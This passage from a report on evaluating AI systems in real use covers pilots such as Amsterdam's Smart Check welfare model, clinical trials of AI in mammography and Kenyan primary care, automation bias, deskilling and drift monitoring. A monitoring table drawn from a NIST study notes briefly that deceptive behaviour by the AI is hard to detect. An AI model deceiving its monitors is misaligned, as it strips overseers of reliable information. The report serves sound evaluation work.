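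*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a similar effort by the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. FRAME is building a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of remote participants carry out set tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants describe how they used a tool, what else they used it for and whether they gave up on it. A "metrics hub" is meant to turn these accounts into regular indicators of usefulness and friction. Sponsors pay for the trials, so an organisation doesn't have to build its own test or expose its data.

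FRAME could reveal common misunderstandings cheaply, but its participants work on substitute tasks chosen so that nobody comes to harm. Someone doing a harmless task at home is a poor stand-in for a nurse caring for six patients at 4 a.m. The sandbox is also aimed at areas such as education, media and consumer services, where ordinary users are easier to recruit than intensive-care nurses. A good result in the sandbox would be a reason to run a pilot but could not replace one.

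Holmes and colleagues suggest sorting questions by whether they can be answered from the AI's outputs alone or require observing the system in its setting. The hospital can count alarms per night in the silent trial, but it needs a pilot to learn whether nurses stop answering after a week of false alarms.

### The pilot: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In a pilot, a limited number of people use the AI on real cases with real consequences. It is the first stage that tests the whole human-AI system, but it is usually too small to answer every question about it. If the hospital's 200 deteriorating patients a month are spread evenly over 20 wards, each ward has ten, and the difference between reaching 60% and 70% of them in time is one patient. A month on one ward can therefore show that nurses misread the alarm or have no time to answer it, but not that the hospital will meet its target.

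Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications with a model, Smart Check, is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and documents to journalists. Caseworkers pass doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was meant to send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of investigations ending in rejection, while avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming the caseworkers. *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, adds that the city hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

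The model used 15 pieces of information, including income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. It did not use nationality or gender, though its designers knew that other data could stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further checks. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

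The city had to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice mattered. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

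The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

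The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which came from past investigations. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to the MIT Technology Review story that the Pulitzer Center republished. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

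The pilot contradicted both claims. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

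The excess of flags probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Such a difference can greatly reduce the share of flags that are right. The table implies that the original model flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26% of those who didn't. About 60% of its flags were right, but only because nearly half of the Dutch applicants in those data deserved investigation. If 7% had deserved it, about 11% of the flags would have been right. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold of 0.56.

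The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. The team had also turned to reweighting because of the results on the 2021–22 applications, so its success on those applications was weak evidence that it would work on new ones. For the same reason, a hospital that adjusts its alert after a disappointing silent trial should run another trial on new patients before starting a pilot.

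The accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible. Both may be describing the employee who checked each flagged application. That check finds applications flagged by mistake, but it doesn't show which applicants caseworkers would have picked without the model.

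De Koning, who worked on the project, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine and test it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm.

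### Did the evaluation work, or should the project not have begun?

On one reading, the trial ended as it should. The city looked for bias, published its plans, and stopped after about 1,600 applications, before the model could affect everyone who applied for welfare. If it had relied on a replay alone, it would have approved the model. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

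The other reading is that the city tested the wrong thing. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected before the pilot, partly because the model might discriminate. De Zwart, a critic who wrote to city officials, said Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a city may legitimately use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, and suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said the city had told councillors about the project but had not asked them to vote on it. Safeguards added later may not win people over. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society's report on a study of benefit recipients, notes that even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

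The two readings are compatible. The pilot did what it was designed to do, which was to test whether the model selected people accurately and evenly. No pilot could have shown whether Amsterdam should select people for investigation in this way. That was a question for the council and the people affected, who should have had their say before the city spent years on the model.

Stopping also had drawbacks, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias its own tests had revealed, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". A pilot plan should therefore specify what will happen to the old process if the new one fails.

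### Staged release

If the pilot succeeds, the hospital can extend the alert a few wards at a time. This shows whether the result holds among staff who didn't volunteer and patients who differ from those in the pilot. It can also reveal problems that appear only when many wards use the alert, such as a laboratory falling behind because every ward orders extra blood tests after an alert.

The hospital should look at each ward separately. Suppose that before the alert was introduced, four wards with equal numbers of deteriorating patients each reached 60% of them in time. If three wards rise to 80% and the fourth falls to 45%, the average is 71%, which meets the 70% target even though one ward has become more dangerous. The hospital should pause the release until someone finds out why the fourth ward got worse, and that ward should go back to its old method in the meantime.

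The hospital can go back to the old method only if it has kept the paper warning score and staff who can still use it. Keeping some wards on the old method also provides a comparison throughout the release, something Amsterdam may have lost. The comparison is fairer if the hospital randomises the order in which wards get the system, because managers would otherwise tend to start with the keenest teams. Even a careful release is too short to reveal very rare harms or habits that take years to form.

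## Measuring what people and the AI achieve together

Suppose the hospital's staff reached 60% of deteriorating patients in time during the year before the alert and 70% during the year after. The alert may have caused the rise, but so may a mild winter, a dozen new nurses or the attention managers give to any new project. The effect of the alert is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened on the same wards without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so evaluators have to estimate it from other patients or an earlier period.

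### Choosing a comparison

The most direct method is to choose at random which patients the alert covers, so that the two groups differ only by chance in age, illness and everything else that affects the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 70%, the hospital would need about 700 deteriorating patients, which it sees in three and a half months. The main threat is contamination, because the same nurses care for both groups. If nurses leave patients the alert doesn't cover to answer alarms, those patients get worse care than before and the alert looks better than it is. Nurses may also learn from the alarms to spot early signs of trouble in everyone, which would make the alert look worse than it is.

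Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, but the hospital has few wards, and patients on the same ward tend to fare alike because they share staff and routines. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent patients the data are worth:

effective number of patients = actual number ÷ (1 + (patients per ward − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. If ρ is 0.05 and the hospital's 20 wards have 1,200 deteriorating patients in six months, 60 on each ward, those patients provide only about as much information as 300 independent patients. Waiting longer barely helps, because with 20 wards the effective number can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400. To get much more information, the hospital would have to recruit wards elsewhere or use a design that also includes earlier data from each ward.

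In a stepped introduction, a hospital that already plans to release an alert a few wards at a time draws the order by lot. It can then compare each ward with its own earlier record and with the wards still waiting. The main threat to this comparison is anything else that changes over the same months, because most of the early data come from wards without the alert and most of the late data from wards with it. The analysis has to separate those changes from the alert's effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a stepped trial at four stroke centres, where software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team through a group messaging system. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the system in place. The trial was large enough to test timing but not how well patients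 recovered. It also tested the software and the messaging together, so it doesn't show whether messaging alone would have been enough.

If every ward gets the alert on the same day, evaluators can only compare results before and after. The main threat to this comparison is that something else was changing too. Suppose the share of patients reached in time had already been rising by half a percentage point a month. The second-year average would have been 66% without the alert, and evaluators could attribute only four of the ten points to it. A long series of monthly figures lets them project such a trend forward. This doesn't help if the hospital hired the dozen nurses in the week the alert went live, so a similar hospital without the alert is a useful second comparison.

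### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of the MASAI trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned each of 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading her mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and the software also helped them find suspicious areas.

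The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just below that threshold. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it does not show whether it is better.

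Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women in each group got a correct all-clear. An earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises, found that AI raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may be overdiagnosed.

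The MASAI result applies to one combination of software, radiologists and reading rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A clinic that installs the newer version will send a different set of mammograms to two radiologists, so its human-AI system, though quite possibly better, will be one that MASAI did not test.

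### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can then proceed without changing anything.

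*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, then judged the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

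OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the visits. The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits instead, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the physicians' 13%, so using only the AI judge to save money would have produced a much larger estimate of the benefit.

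Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, and counted the visits in each group that ended with a red signal unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the signals had almost as many of these visits as those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians, had respected colleagues promote the tool, and gave each clinician a private ranking. After that, unresolved signals became much rarer. The effect that Korom and colleagues measured is therefore partly due to the coaching, and a clinic that installs the software without it may gain less.

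A second trial, published in June 2026, tested for an effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because clinicians would remember what they had learned from the tool when treating patients without it. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

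After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted figures differ in direction because patients were spread unevenly. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and less than 9% of those in the other group. This can easily happen when a trial randomises about a hundred clinicians instead of thousands of patients. Contamination was also possible, because clinicians from both groups worked side by side and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some who should not have had it.

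The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers again rated notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. Better plans ought to make patients healthier eventually, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths.

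### When people accept or reject the AI's answer

A trial can establish that a team of people and AI does better or worse, but explaining the result requires a closer look at individual decisions. Evaluators can sort cases by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. The person accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases this gives:

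| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 cases) | 855: team right | 45: team wrong |
| AI wrong (100 cases) | 60: team wrong | 40: team right |

The team is right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases, or 89.5%. The AI alone would have been right in 900. The person has caught 40 errors and introduced 45.

This calculation assumes that rejecting a right answer always produces a wrong one. That is always true when only two answers are possible, such as "investigate" and "don't investigate", but it can be false when several answers are acceptable. For example, a doctor who rejects the AI's choice of antibiotic may prescribe another that works just as well. If that happened in 15 of the 45 cases, the team would be right in 910 cases, more than the AI.

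With the assumption in place, the person improves on the AI only if

share of errors corrected ÷ share of right answers rejected > AI's right answers ÷ AI's wrong answers

In the example, the left side is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 and the right side is 900 ÷ 100 = 9, so the person just misses the requirement. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the right side would be 99, and someone who still corrected 40% of its errors could reject only about one in 250 of its right answers and still meet the requirement.

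This result alone does not justify removing the person, because the table counts every error equally. Correcting 40 errors that would each have killed someone outweighs 45 needless delays. Filling in the table also requires knowing the right answer in each case, and a log of overrides records only that someone rejected the AI's answer, not who was right.

Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the Penda tool's red signals. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716. The main weakness of the clinicians and tool together was that clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. A more accurate model would have done little to fix this, but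 the coaching in the earlier study seems to have helped.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguished augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the figures, teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. Teams outperformed the better member when that was the person (0.46) and did worse when it was the AI (−0.54).

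Most of those experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the work with software that automatically finds and adds new studies. Its latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better member, the same pattern as before with five times as much evidence. If AI is now the better member on more tasks than it was in 2024, teams may also do worse than their AI alone more often, unless people design the collaboration to prevent this.

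MASAI and the Penda trials had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show whether the people added anything to the AI. They tested augmentation, which is the right thing to test for a clinic that would never let the AI decide alone.

Sánchez suggests that how much people benefit from AI help depends on how easily they can check its output. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial by Goh and others that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The difficulty of checking GPT-4's answers could explain why the doctors gained so little from it, but nobody has tested this directly.

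### When the AI is wrong

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to fill, because a good AI makes few errors and evaluators may not know which they are. One solution is to plant errors. In an experiment Sánchez describes, Dratsch and others showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

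This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The figures don't apply to a real clinic, where a mistake would have consequences and the AI would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. People can also accept bad human advice in this way. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

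An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The hospital should therefore test its nurses on cases where a patient deteriorates but no alarm sounds, as well as on false alarms. Training may not be enough to protect them. In a trial with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, those shown planted errors in the AI's output still reasoned less accurately than those who weren't. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

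Researchers can sometimes study accidental errors instead of planting them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the algorithm wrong data about some families, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. It would have been unethical to arrange this as an experiment. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been and compared the workers' decisions when the scores were correct with their decisions when the scores were faulty.

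The workers had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which presumably helped them notice when a score did not fit. This result is more encouraging than that of the mammogram experiment, and it comes from real decisions. However, the study judged scores against those the algorithm would have given with correct data, which may also be wrong about a family. It therefore does not show that the workers protected the right children.

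### Whether people lose the skill

People may also do worse without the AI after growing used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. After that, the date determined whether doctors used the AI for an examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

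The study compared one period before with one period after, so something else that changed between them could explain the fall in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work could have left doctors tired or hurried, causing them to miss more growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may only have changed their habits. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

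In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, which is dangerous only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

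A Norwegian trial has since partly answered them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Among experienced doctors, the share barely changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group.

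Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a habit of waiting for the AI, and the habit may fade once doctors stop using it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

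If the Polish effect is real, it also undermines some randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that when doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others, a decline in their unaided work will exaggerate the AI's benefit. Comparing both groups with the period before anyone used AI would reveal this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. For the hospital, that would mean checking how many deteriorating patients nurses reach while the alert is down for maintenance.

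### Whether a supervisor can notice and act in time

Many systems rely on a human supervisor as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, but the supervisor may not notice a mistake or have time to act on it. Evaluations have to test for both problems and measure what effect the supervisor's intervention has.

Suppose the military base runs 50 drills with the guns disabled, and in each one a dummy bystander enters the target zone three seconds before the guns would fire. The guard notices the dummy in 45 drills and presses the stop button in 40, but the stop takes effect in time in only 28. A questionnaire about whether the guard saw the bystander would give a success rate of 90%, but the stop would have protected the bystander in only 56% of drills. The recorded times show which step failed or took too long in the other 22 drills, and so whether the base needs a better screen, a simpler decision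 or a faster stop mechanism.

Penda's clinicians had similar trouble with timing. Staff who watched them work found that the tool had become too slow for its advice to be useful, a problem that testing before the launch had not revealed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, so even a correct warning came too late. In both cases a qualified person was present and could overrule the decision.

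A drill can easily make guards look better at catching errors than they are in normal work, because people watch more closely when they expect a test. The drivers in the simulator study by George and colleagues, for example, knew that the automation might fail. The base should therefore tell guards that drills will happen but not when, and put the errors after long stretches in which the machine is right. The drill should also include many occasions when nothing is wrong, since a guard who stopped the guns every time would otherwise get a perfect score. In *SPHERE*, a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state whether participants are the intended users. Here the participants should be the guards who work the night shift, with their usual number of screens to watch, and not the instructors who trained them.

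In a hospital, planting a wrong alarm or silencing a correct one could injure a real patient. Nurses can work with simulated patients instead, or a second clinician can stand by to correct the error before it affects anyone. Running the same cases without the supervisor shows how many mistakes the supervisor prevents and how many new ones they make.

Noticing an error also doesn't help if the person lacks the authority or confidence to act on it. If a nurse needs a doctor's permission to depart from the AI's recommendation, the drill should include the doctor, and the measured response time should include the wait for the doctor to answer the phone.

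## Monitoring performance in operation

A trial or drill shows only how the alert performed while it ran. The hospital may use the alert for years, while patients, treatments, staff and laboratory equipment change, so it has to keep measuring whether its claims still hold. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study of 128 combinations of model and dataset, of which 91% got worse over time. The combinations came from many fields, so the figure doesn't predict how many medical tools will decline, but it is a good reason to check.

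### What to record from the first day

Each time the alert scores a patient, the hospital should store the score, the time, the alarm threshold and the inputs as the software received them, including any gaps. A laboratory may correct a result the next day, and the corrected record won't show what the AI received. The log should also identify the software version. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends a locked version for each clinical release, with a record of the data and supporting software used to build it. It also warns that a new analyser or batch of reagents can shift laboratory data. If performance drops, these records help investigators work out whether a software update or a new blood analyser was the cause.

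The log should also show when a nurse saw the alarm, when someone examined the patient, which treatment the patient received and whether it had begun before the alarm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the number of alerts, staff override rates and response times among the things to monitor alongside accuracy. The hospital also needs each patient's outcome, the date it became known, and the number of patients the alert did not score because it was down. Nurses should know who can see their response times. If they expect punishment for slow responses, some will acknowledge the alarm at once and examine the patient later.

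### What practitioners monitor and what they lack

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for its AI consortium. The paper reports over 250 attendees in total, but its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers, which produced six categories of monitoring. The hospital examples in this table were added for this report.

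| Category | Question | Example at the hospital | Gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of deteriorating patients the alert catches | Few reliable outcomes to check against; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours the alert is down | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Time nurses take to respond | Little research on how people and AI affect each other |
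| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Tampering with the inputs | Deceptive behaviour by the AI is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Use on wards outside the approved domain | Complex and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on the care of other patients | No settled measures of benefit |

Other problems affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards, and developers and users share little information. Monitoring also costs money and requires scarce experts, while competition encourages developers to release systems quickly. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

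Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected them. If so, the hospital will find less guidance on how its nurses respond to alarms than on how its software performs. The report collects opinions and tests no methods. It also concentrates on generative AI, and its literature search ended in June 2025. Statisticians already have well-developed tools for alerts that predict a yes-or-no outcome.

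### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the outcomes or in the relation between them. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three forms.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a patient with given inputs is still at the same risk. This would happen if a nearby geriatric hospital closed and its patients came to the wards. The alert might do worse because its training data contained few patients like them.

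In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before. In a bad flu season, 400 of the hospital's 10,000 patients might deteriorate instead of 200. If the alert still catches 80% of them and raises false alarms for 10% of the rest, it produces 320 true alarms and 960 false ones. Although the software is no better or worse, the share of alarms that are true rises from 14% to 25%, and checking the alarms now takes 213 hours, which exceeds the 200-hour limit.

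In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different. For example, if doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the heart, a normal pulse becomes less reassuring.

Real events can combine all three. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used sepsis algorithm raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the extra alerts probably disrupted care. The pandemic changed who was in hospital, how many became dangerously ill and what a fever was likely to indicate.

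### Checking inputs while outcomes are pending

Outcomes can arrive late. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. Inputs are available immediately, so evaluators can compare this month's with those from the silent trial. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

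D = largest value of |share of patients below x now − share below x before|

If 40% of patients used to be under 60 and only 34% are now, D for age is at least six percentage points. With 10,000 patients in each sample, any D above about 1.9 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A large hospital will therefore keep finding statistically significant changes that don't matter, so it should decide in advance how big a change deserves attention. The test also checks only one input at a time. Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare many inputs together, but they can miss real changes when there are too many inputs for the number of patients.

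No test on inputs alone can reveal concept drift, because the inputs may not change. Dolin and colleagues therefore use a detected shift as a reason to test performance. This second test, which requires outcome data, checks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount doctors consider important.

### Control charts

A control chart plots an indicator over time with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. For a proportion, the usual limits are

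p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the normal proportion and n is the number of cases in each period. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For the alert's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, p is 80% and n is 200 a month. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the lower limit is 71.5%.

If sensitivity falls to 70%, the drop is 3.5 standard errors. The monthly figure will still vary around 70%, so the chart has about a 70% chance of signalling in the first month. Detecting the same drop takes much longer in small groups. If only 10 patients in a subgroup deteriorate each month, the drop reaches three standard errors after 144 cases, or about 14 months, and the chart then has only about a 50% chance of signalling. An alert could therefore perform poorly for one group of patients for more than a year while the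 overall chart looked normal.

An alert in use can have few cases even before patients are divided into subgroups. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports on an alert in live use at a hospital where 86 deteriorations occurred among 2,625 patients in three months. Its amber alarm caught 20% of them. If that share halved to 10% and deteriorations continued at the same rate, the drop would take five months to reach three standard errors.

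An ordinary control chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to notice small, lasting declines. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls:

new total = old total + expected catches − actual catches − allowance

The total returns to zero whenever it would become negative, and the allowance keeps ordinary bad luck from pushing it up. The hospital might use an allowance of 3 patients (about half a standard error) and a limit of 28 (about five standard errors). If sensitivity slips to 76%, the alert catches about 152 patients a month instead of 160. After subtracting the allowance from this shortfall of 8, the total grows by 5 a month and passes the limit in the sixth month. The ordinary chart would take about a year on average to detect the same fall. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the CUSUM chart takes two months, slightly longer than the ordinary chart, so it makes sense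 to run both.

The same method can monitor the AI's output before anyone knows the outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests this on AI that reads medical scans. A statistical model first estimates, from details such as age and sex, how likely the AI is to report a finding on each scan. The chart then adds up evidence that the odds of a finding have doubled or halved. For a doubling, each scan adds

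ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) if the AI reports a finding, or ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)) if it does not

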